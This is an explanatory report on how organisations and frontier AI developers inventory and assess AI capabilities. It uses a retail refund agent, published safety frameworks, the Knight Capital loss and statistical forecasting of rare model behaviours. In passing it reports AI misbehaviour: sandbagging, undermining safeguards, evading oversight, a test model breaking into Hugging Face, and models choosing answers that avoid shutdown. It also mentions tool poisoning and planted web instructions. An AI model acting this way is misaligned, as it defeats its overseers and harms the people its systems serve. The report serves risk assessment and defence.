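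Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, work from both ends. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, in which analysts trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. For AI, they group the things an analyst should examine into four categories:

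- capabilities, such as reasoning and planning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or computer security;
- affordances, which here include the system's inputs and configuration as well as its surroundings;
- impact domains, meaning the people, parts of society or natural systems that could suffer harm.

Analysts can work forward from a capability to the harm it might cause, or backward from an impact domain to what might cause harm there. The taxonomy has five levels, running from these broad categories down to individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let categories overlap, because real risks cross boundaries and a strict division could leave gaps. They offer the hazards at the lowest levels as illustrations and expect assessors to add their own. They recommend MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques used by computer attackers, as one source. An assessor might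 start with its entry on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access), add AI-written phishing aimed at particular individuals, and file it under knowledge of psychology.

ARC's categories describe actions, so none is equivalent to the domain knowledge category. The refund agent's model may know a good deal about how refund fraud works, and a customer could ask it for advice. The retailer could miss this risk with an ARC list, where such advice would be part of an ordinary chat.

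Wisakanto and colleagues then look for hazards in three ways. One is bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor asks what would become possible if one item were at the highest level plausible for the system and everything else stayed the same. For the refund agent, the assessor could assume the widest access to orders that its database account might allow, leaving the model and the other tools unchanged. If that makes a new kind of theft possible, someone needs to check exactly what the account permits.

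Assessors also separate harm caused by incompetence, such as refunding the wrong customer, from harm caused by competence, such as writing an excellent email for a fraudster. An assessor who asks only how each function might fail could overlook the second kind. Finally, assessors examine how the items on the list interact. Reading the order database and sending email are both ordinary in customer service, but together they let the refund agent send every customer a convincing message about a genuine purchase.

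A backward search finds only harms that someone has thought of, and it requires expertise. Khoo and colleagues consider the threat-modelling methods used in computer security too complex for many developers without security training. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues covers harms to society at large from general-purpose AI, and they accept less detail in exchange for broader coverage. A retailer assessing one agent doesn't need the whole framework. Working backward from half a dozen feared outcomes, chosen with help from the fraud and customer-service teams, would already reveal much that a function list does not show.

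### From vendors' documents

An organisation that buys its model can't see how the developer trained it, but the model may come with a system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's abilities, the tests run on it and its known weaknesses. The assessor can learn from the card about abilities unrelated to the intended use, such as skill at finding software flaws, which a team building a customer-service agent is unlikely to put on a function list.

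However, a system card describes the model under the developer's test conditions and doesn't cover the retailer's database or payment permission. Khoo and colleagues seem to regard it as a supplement. Their draft controls include reading the system card to inform the risk assessment, but only as a best practice for high-risk systems. They require everyone to test several models for performance and safety before deployment, which they call a "cardinal" control.

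Documents about tools are often more useful, especially technical references that list every operation. The retailer connected the refund agent to its mail server so that the agent could send email. The server's documentation might show that the same account can read incoming mail. If so, the agent can read private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can send it text. A short product description would probably mention only the intended use.

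Tool documents can also be wrong, sometimes deliberately. Khoo and colleagues describe tool poisoning, in which an attacker alters a tool or its interface so that an agent does something harmful without any sign of it. They therefore advise developers to treat every tool's description and output as untrusted, and to try unfamiliar tool servers in isolation before using them in a live system. An assessor can apply the same caution to the inventory by adding capabilities based on a vendor's document but removing them only after testing. For example, a claim that an account can't delete records needs to be tested before it is accepted, like the entries in the boundary statement.

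### The refund agent's list

The retailer starts with the eight functions it already knows and compares them with the 12 categories on GovTech's website. Each function fits best in a different category, although some could also go elsewhere. The retailer then goes through the taxonomy from the top and adds two more categories: Planning and Goal Management, and Tool Use. Neither matches a function on the original list, because no one had thought of planning a reply or choosing a tool as something the agent does for customers. Khoo and colleagues assign Tool Use only to agents that can choose between tools, as the refund agent can.

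| ARC category | What the refund agent does | A risk in the draft register |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and Goal Management | Works out the steps needed to resolve a complaint | A plan that overlooks safety |
| Tool Use | Chooses which tool to use at each step | Choosing the wrong tool |
| Multimodal Understanding and Generation | Chats with customers | False statements that customers believe |
| Official Communication | Sends email from the company's address | Promises the company never meant to make |
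| Business Transactions | Issues refunds of up to $200 | Payments outside the approved limits |
| Internet and Search Access | Searches the web | Instructions planted on websites |
| Other Programmatic Interfaces | Files tickets through an internal API | Misuse of an unfamiliar interface |
| Code Execution | Runs Python code to produce reports | Running insecure or malicious code |
| File and Data Management | Reads and updates orders | Overwriting or deleting records |
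| System Management | Resets customers' passwords | Incorrect system settings |

An assessor can put password resets in the right category, System Management, and still miss the risk of account theft. The draft register has two risks in that category, incorrect settings and overloaded systems, and neither describes a thief who persuades the agent to reset another customer's password. The register lists the closest risk, weak checks on who may use a tool, among the risks of tools in general. An assessor who began with the harm, a stolen customer account, would reach the password function directly.

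The table is therefore only an outline. Under File and Data Management, the retailer adds entries for redirecting parcels and marking orders as returned, which the backward search found. Under Official Communication, it notes whether the mail account lets the system read messages as well as send them. Each entry also names the tool and its limits, so that a change to either is easy to trace.

The retailer records why it left the remaining two categories empty. Agent Delegation doesn't apply because employees handle the tickets and the agent has no other agents to direct. Computer Use doesn't apply because the agent works entirely through programmatic connections, provided that its Python interpreter has no library for controlling a browser or desktop. The retailer needs to check that condition against the libraries named in the boundary statement.

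## How AI developers choose which capabilities to assess

The retailer can assess everything its refund agent does, because the agent has eight functions and a known set of tools. The developer of the underlying model has a much harder task, because the model can program, translate and give advice on almost any subject, and customers will connect it to tools the developer has never seen. Frontier developers therefore choose a few dangerous capabilities to test in depth and name these capabilities in their safety frameworks.

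Twelve companies have published safety frameworks in line with promises they made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of the twelve monitor between two and four areas of risk. The same four areas recur: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

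### What the developers track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* cover many of the same capabilities, but the three developers select them in different ways.

| Developer | What it tracks | How a capability gets onto the list | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | It meets five criteria | Five areas are under research; usage rules and monitoring deal with others |
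| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Early research suggests that serious risks are most likely there | Google's general safety practices apply, and research into other areas continues |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity; loss of control | Experts link it to a catastrophic outcome | Some outcomes are under investigation; wider company governance deals with others |

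OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each tracked category. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. "Critical" is for capabilities that would create a new kind of threat, and for these OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

Capabilities that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories but might still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. The five so far are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to studying how each could cause harm and to developing better tests. For the tracked categories, it makes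 the stronger commitment to measure them at every deployment the framework covers.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. It calls these Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and concern significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second if it can discover details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

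The new levels should give earlier warning in areas already on the list, but they don't add any areas. Cyber and manipulation still have only the higher level. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, frontierrisk welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on the company's internal judgement.

Meta works backward from harms. Its staff and outside experts define a catastrophic outcome, describe scenarios that could lead to it, and identify the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. Meta chooses tests for each model rather than using a fixed set. It predicts a new model's capabilities by comparing it with similar existing models, then uses early results to decide which further tests to run.

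Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of the usual areas, so version 2.2 left out at least one. Anthropic was one of only three companies to score above 10 per cent for explaining what it had excluded. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026, after they had finished their assessment, so these findings may not hold for the new policy.

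In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its framework, with outside organisations involved. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it did so because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and because OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

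In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached one, and the announcement still linked to the 2025 version. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described OpenAI's work on another framework, for structured arguments about the risks of continuing a training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its models. The 2025 criteria are the relevant ones here because OpenAI classified Astra under that version.

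### OpenAI's five criteria

A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these conditions:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
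- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Helping a novice to make a known biological weapon meets all five criteria fairly clearly. It is easy to describe how such help could lead to mass death, and OpenAI has tests for five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to its release. A novice with the tools of 2021 would have struggled to make one, and nobody can undo the release of a pathogen once it has started to spread.

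OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons capabilities until April 2025, then made them a Research Category. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't study the risk fully, and that a weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for material and equipment affects how likely the harm is, whereas OpenAI's point about classified knowledge concerns only its ability to measure the risk, and difficulty measuring a risk doesn't reduce it.

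### The case for a short list

OpenAI believes that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it set a high threshold for assessing a capability so that those risks would get enough attention. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 changes to the company's framework as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

The strongest practical reason to limit the number of tracked categories is the work each one requires. OpenAI has to describe how harm could occur, set thresholds, test each covered model and prepare safeguards. The tests are meant to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use its strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that almost never refuses. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for more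 evidence, such as laboratory studies. The retailer could keep an unused category in its taxonomy with almost no effort, but another tracked category would commit OpenAI to repeating this work for each covered model.

Categories with strict consequences also need reliable tests. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company could easily argue that such a rule didn't apply if nobody could measure whether its model had reached that level.

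OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a short list of capabilities to assess, but all three say that other policies cover a broader range of risks. Those policies don't have to use the same tests or thresholds, so a capability moved to them can receive much less scrutiny.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its safety framework in April 2025. It argued that the risks didn't meet the framework's criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on rules against using its products for political manipulation, and on investigating misuse such as influence operations.

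Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Meta's three areas don't include manipulation.

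OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity and speed seem the most likely. A propaganda campaign rarely kills thousands of people directly, and it may take months to work, which gives others time to respond. Persuasion might also fail the "net new" criterion, since influence campaigns are much older than language models, but a harm also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Both are plausible for a system that can talk to millions of people at once.

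Google DeepMind agrees that manipulation would probably cause harm more slowly than some other threats and that society has ways to defend itself, and it uses those points to argue against the most expensive security measures for models capable of it. Under its criteria, OpenAI considers speed earlier, when deciding whether to track a capability at all. Google DeepMind's order seems safer because keeping a capability on the list gives someone a reason to check whether the reassuring assumptions still hold. For the same reason, GovTech was right to include its fact-checker's file access and then score the deletion risk low.

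A developer can list a capability without having a good test for it. Google DeepMind calls its capability level for manipulation exploratory and expects it may change substantially. Testers have to choose which high-stakes situations to simulate and decide how large a change in belief is dangerous. A poor test could make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI's alternative is to watch for misuse after release. This has an advantage for influence operations, because their success depends on things that a test of the model can't measure, such as how many fake accounts the operators control and whether anyone reads their posts. But monitoring works only once people are using the model, and only where the developer can see what they do with it. To find out before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, a developer would need a capability test, even a rough one.

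Persuasion can also be one step in a cyberattack. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people, when a cyberattack requires it. A model good at this could get a password from an employee without finding a flaw in the software. Tests of long-range autonomy might reveal the skill, but a developer that had stopped assessing persuasion altogether would have less reason to test for it separately.

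Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the 2025 changes for their clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while others raised concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk, but acknowledged that some of the same criticisms applied to other developers.

### How the EU's Code widens the search

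European law has since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's public risk documents. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets the Code and a similar Californian law. The framework covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

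The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for deaths or serious injuries is in the thousands.

So far, adding manipulation seems to have changed the list of risks more than the testing. OpenAI divides each of the other three risks into three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation yet and describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It still thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

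Manipulation shows why the Code has developers consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. The capability is changing someone's mind in conversation. A relevant propensity would be a tendency to flatter or mislead users unprompted. Relevant affordances might include memory of earlier conversations or permission to post on social media. Two products built on the same model could be equally persuasive, but only one that stores earlier conversations could exploit fears a user mentioned last month.

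Under its framework, Google DeepMind similarly considers the "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances" of its models when identifying risks. But the framework's levels mostly describe what a model can do or help someone do. The company considers propensities again later, when it decides whether the remaining risk from misalignment or automated AI research is acceptable. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes propensities earlier in two cases, defining sandbagging and undermining safeguards each as an ability combined with a propensity.

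This wider search gives a developer more places to look for risks, but it doesn't determine which risks to test thoroughly. A model has many propensities, and customers can give it affordances that the developer never planned. Developers still have to choose what to test, so outsiders need to know what they left out and why.

### What the scoring study found

Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the twelve companies had committed to in writing. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, producing 780 scores. Zero meant that the framework didn't mention the subject, 50 that it covered it moderately with important gaps,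 and 100 that it met the highest possible standard. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones.

One researcher gave the initial scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and a second gave the initial scores for governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. They published their reasons and the passages they relied on, so readers can see the basis for each score.

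The median company scored 18 per cent overall and 16 per cent for identifying risks. OpenAI scored highest for identifying risks, at 32 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 26, Meta at 23 and Google DeepMind at 22. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 47 per cent for identifying risks if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

Companies covered known risks better than they explained why they had left others out. Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent for covering known risks and OpenAI scored 63 per cent, although only Google DeepMind covered all four usual areas. OpenAI scored higher because it treated autonomy in more detail, splitting it into several subcategories. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for explaining exclusions. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Meta had published criteria for including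 risks but had not explained why the excluded risks did not meet them.

Cohere, which develops models for businesses, had the lowest overall score but gave a reason for some of its exclusions. It left out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered the research on them immature and often unclear about how harm would occur. Because Cohere explained its decision, others can dispute it. They could argue, for example, that immature research is a reason to investigate further.

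A score of 16 per cent measures how closely a company's written commitments match a standard that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, with weights that they chose. It doesn't mean that the company has found 16 per cent of the risks, because nobody knows how many there are. The study can show that one company has made a promise that another hasn't, which makes it harder for the second to claim that such a promise is impractical. It can also reveal gaps shared by the whole industry.

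A framework's score can't show whether a company keeps its promises or whether its methods work. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. A company can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues didn't count research papers, because a company may have since abandoned the practice. And a framework could earn a good score for thresholds that are far too high to be useful.

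Rankings depend on what the raters choose to count. In this study, Meta scored 21 per cent overall and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because all six researchers were at SaferAI, which had contributed to the framework of G42, the company in third place. The conclusions about gaps common to all twelve companies are more reliable than the exact order.

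### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Companies scored lowest on finding new kinds of risk, all between 0 and 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to make it misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process designed to find categories of risk that weren't already on its list.

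This gap makes a short list more dangerous. Under Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reaches none of the defined levels, the company considers its risk acceptable for further development and release, because such a model shouldn't have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. But the levels come from scenarios Google DeepMind has already thought of. The company says it continues to look for other areas of risk and will update its approach "as appropriate", which gives outsiders little to check.

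Stelling and colleagues want developers to commit to open-ended red-teaming, where testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. They also want companies to use the findings in their account of how harm could occur. Otherwise, testers might discover an unexpected ability that never affects what the company tests next. No company scored above 10 per cent on using the findings this way either.

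Version 2 of Meta's framework contains a more definite process than most in the study. Meta holds periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, or new ways of reaching known ones, and designs tests for any they find. The workshops also help Meta decide whether models with new capabilities might create new risks. Experts in a workshop can recognise that a familiar ability would be useful to a criminal, but may not guess that a model has an unexpected one. Open-ended testers have a better chance of discovering such an ability but may not realise what a criminal could do with it, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

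California's law gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised a specific search every six months would be easier to penalise than one that promised to remain alert. But the law also gives outsiders some hope that companies will carry out the commitments they do make.

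A vendor's framework is a poor guide to everyday harms. The retailer's refund agent might talk customers out of refunds they are owed, and a developer could follow any of these frameworks without testing for that. Even Google DeepMind's manipulation level concerns harm on a severe scale. The retailer should therefore add this kind of persuasion to its own inventory of capabilities and test for it, perhaps by having employees pose as customers with valid claims and recording whether the agent persuades them to drop their claims.

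## Capabilities that are rarely used

Customers ask the refund agent to reset a password in about 1 session in 5,000, so most people at the retailer have probably never seen it happen. The agent may also have functions that no one has ever used, and its model may have abilities that would never show up in conversations about parcels. An assessor has to look for each of these three kinds of capability in a different place.

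| What is rare | Example from the refund agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A function that people seldom use | Password resets | Complete usage logs, searched by tool and operation |
| A function that is available but that nobody uses | Reading incoming mail, if the mail account allows it | Permissions, tool documentation and code, compared with the logs |
| An ability of the model that ordinary use does not bring out | Finding flaws in software | Tests designed to elicit it |

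### Why usage logs miss rare functions

An assessor who wants to know what the refund agent does might read a random sample of its past sessions. If a function appears in a fraction *p* of all sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of *n* sessions is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each session has a probability *p* of containing the function, the probability that none of *n* sessions contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For password resets, *p* is 1/5,000, so a sample of 1,000 sessions has an 82 per cent chance of containing no resets.

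To work out how many sessions would give a chance *c* of seeing the function, the assessor can rearrange the formula:

*n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)*

Someone would have to read about 15,000 sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one reset. Few people would read that many, and the sample would contain only three resets on average, too few to judge how well the agent handles them.

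By the same formula, a function that doesn't appear in *n* sessions could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 sessions without a reset, the assessor can say only that resets probably occur in fewer than 3 sessions in 1,000. That limit is 15 times the real rate.

These figures hold only if resets are spread evenly over time. In practice, resets may cluster, for example after the retailer makes everyone choose a new password. A sample from one quiet week would then be even less likely to contain a reset.

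Searching the complete log is much better than sampling it, because a computer can count every tool call, and the count would include even a single password reset among five million sessions. But the search has to cover what each call did, since the log might record "update order" both when the agent corrects a spelling mistake and when it sends a parcel to a new address.

The log also has to go back far enough to include rare uses. One of GovTech Singapore's example controls keeps records of the model's inputs and outputs for 90 days and exports only the critical ones for longer storage. If staff use one of the refund agent's functions only for the January sales, an assessor who searches a 90-day log in June won't find any use of it.

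Even a long log won't include functions that nobody has used. To find them, the assessor lists every operation that the system's permissions and tools allow, then removes the ones that appear in the log. For each remaining operation, the retailer can either withdraw the permission or keep the operation in the inventory. Withdrawing the permission is usually better, since nobody relies on a function they have never used, but the engineer should then check that the operation fails.

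### Disused code at Knight Capital

In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's SMARS system divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, any order with the right setting could still start Power Peg, but it would keep sending child orders even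 after the parent order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

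The programme began on 1 August. The seven updated servers handled its orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders even after it had filled the parent order. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares.

Knight's engineers then made things worse while trying to find the fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code to handle orders there too. Starting around 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

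Knight had reviewed its risk controls during the previous year, as a new SEC rule required. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls in the initial review and confirmed that they worked, without considering what might go wrong inside SMARS. In later reviews, Knight didn't consider whether it needed controls for unused code on its servers. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency had brought under that rule.

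Knight's engineers knew about Power Peg and intended to delete it, so a better list of functions would not have been enough on its own to prevent the loss. An inventory based on their plans would have recorded Power Peg as removed, when it was still on one of the eight servers. The SEC points to two simpler steps that could have helped: a second check of the installation in 2012 and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. A complete inventory could have given someone a reason to do the retest.

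Power Peg went unused for nine years only because nothing switched it on, and a change to another part of the system removed that protection. Its long disuse was therefore weak evidence that it would never run again. An AI agent can use an old tool without any such change. A language model chooses tools from the descriptions it receives, so a tool that the retailer forgot to disconnect is available in every session.

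### Why past use is a poor guide to attacks

Customers who have forgotten their passwords ask for a reset in 1 of every 5,000 sessions, but a thief who wants to take over an account can ask for one in every session.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and performs two resets, on average. If a thief uses a program to open another 500 sessions and obtains a reset in each, the agent performs 502 resets in 10,500 sessions. The rate has risen from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 21 in a day, although neither the agent nor its ordinary customers have changed. Nobody could have predicted this from last year's logs, because the thief wasn't using the agent then.

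Misuse of a function can be easier to detect when the function is rarely used. An increase from 2 resets a day to 502 is obvious, whereas 500 extra refunds might go unnoticed among thousands of normal ones. But the retailer benefits only if it counts resets separately, and it is unlikely to do that if the function isn't in the inventory.

For risks that involve an attacker, it is therefore better to estimate likelihood from how hard the attack would be. On GovTech Singapore's five-point likelihood scale, a score of 5 can mean that an attack requires only basic access, such as a public internet connection and ordinary user input. A score of 2 is for risks that need specific conditions, inside knowledge or a more capable attacker. A thief needs only the public chat window to ask for someone else's password to be reset. Unless the agent checks the customer's identity well, the attack probably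 deserves a 4 or a 5, even though resets are rare.

The past frequency of a capability's use is more useful for assessing the risk of accidents than the risk of attacks. If the agent sometimes resets the wrong account, the number of mistakes will depend partly on how many resets it performs. An assessor can score accidents and attacks as separate risks of the same function, and expect the scores to differ.

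### How scoring can drop a rare capability

Even when a rarely used capability is in the inventory, its risks can fall below the organisation's relevance threshold, in which case controls for them are not mandatory. GovTech Singapore gives three example thresholds for organisations with different attitudes to risk.

Two risks that both score 2 for likelihood can differ in impact. On GovTech Singapore's scale, an impact of 4 can mean a loss of between $100,000 and $1 million, and a 5 can mean more than $1 million.

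| Threshold | Which risks it keeps | Impact 4, likelihood 2 | Impact 5, likelihood 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Both scores at least 3, or impact at least 4 | Kept | Kept |
| Moderate | Both scores at least 3 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Aggressive | Impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | Dropped | Kept |

The moderate threshold drops a catastrophic risk that the aggressive one keeps, because only the moderate threshold has no exception for high impact. This is odd, since GovTech Singapore intends the aggressive threshold for organisations that accept more risk, such as early-stage start-ups. It suggests the moderate threshold for e-commerce, among other sectors, so the retailer would probably choose that one.

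The moderate threshold would keep a $10,000 loss with a likelihood score of 3 and drop a loss of over $1 million with a likelihood score of 2. If the aim is to reduce the average loss, this makes sense only if events with a score of 3 are more than 100 times as common as events with a score of 2. Nobody can check whether they are, because the scale describes likelihood in words.

Elsewhere on the same page, GovTech Singapore gives different examples. A conservative bank might keep risks with an impact of at least 3 and a likelihood of at least 2, while a start-up might keep only those with an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 2. Both risks would meet either threshold. An organisation's treatment of rare disasters could therefore depend on which example it copied.

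GovTech Singapore tells organisations to adjust the scales and thresholds to their own circumstances, try them on two or three real systems first, and change any threshold that misses critical risks. A trial on so few systems may not include any rare but severe risks, however, so it helps to test the threshold on invented ones too. The retailer could then add a rule that keeps every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. This would mean more work on controls, but only for risks that could cost the company over $1 million or cause comparable harm.

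A scoring mistake and a weak threshold can together exclude the password risk from the assessment. One stolen account might cost the retailer very little, but a thief who repeats the attack hundreds of times could cause losses with an impact of 4. If the assessor bases likelihood on past use and scores it 2, the moderate threshold excludes the risk. If the assessor considers how easy the attack is and scores likelihood 4, all three thresholds include it.

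### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Scores from 1 to 5 are crude, and developers sometimes need a better estimate of how often a model will do something it never did in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate one. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

They start from the fact that a model can give different answers to the same question. A request that it refuses 99 times might succeed on the hundredth. They call the probability that a particular query produces a particular behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

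*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

When all the probabilities are equal, this is the same as the formula for password resets. In practice they are very unequal, and most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective queries. A small test probably won't include the most effective ones, so Jones and colleagues estimate how effective they would be:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set.
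2. They convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the test queries score at least that high.
4. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction: log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the fraction.
5. They extend the line to a larger *n* to estimate the highest score among that many queries, then convert it back into a probability.

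The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

In the main experiment, researchers tried to obtain from four Claude models instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to elicit the instructions. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was a factor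 of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method's estimates were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the highest ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers that increased its power or kept it from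 being switched off. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but they couldn't test this, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running them all. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. This assumption is weakest where the forecast matters most, because a determined attacker changes tactics after each refusal. Because each forecast depends on only ten queries, a different test set can also produce quite a different forecast.

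The method also requires someone to specify the behaviour in advance, so it can improve the likelihood score of a capability already in the inventory but can't reveal a missing one. The retailer could write 1,000 requests to reset another customer's password and run each one many times in a test copy of the refund agent. It might find that none of them succeeds more than 1 time in 200, but that among 100,000 such requests at least one would probably succeed half the time.

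### How much testing effort changes the result

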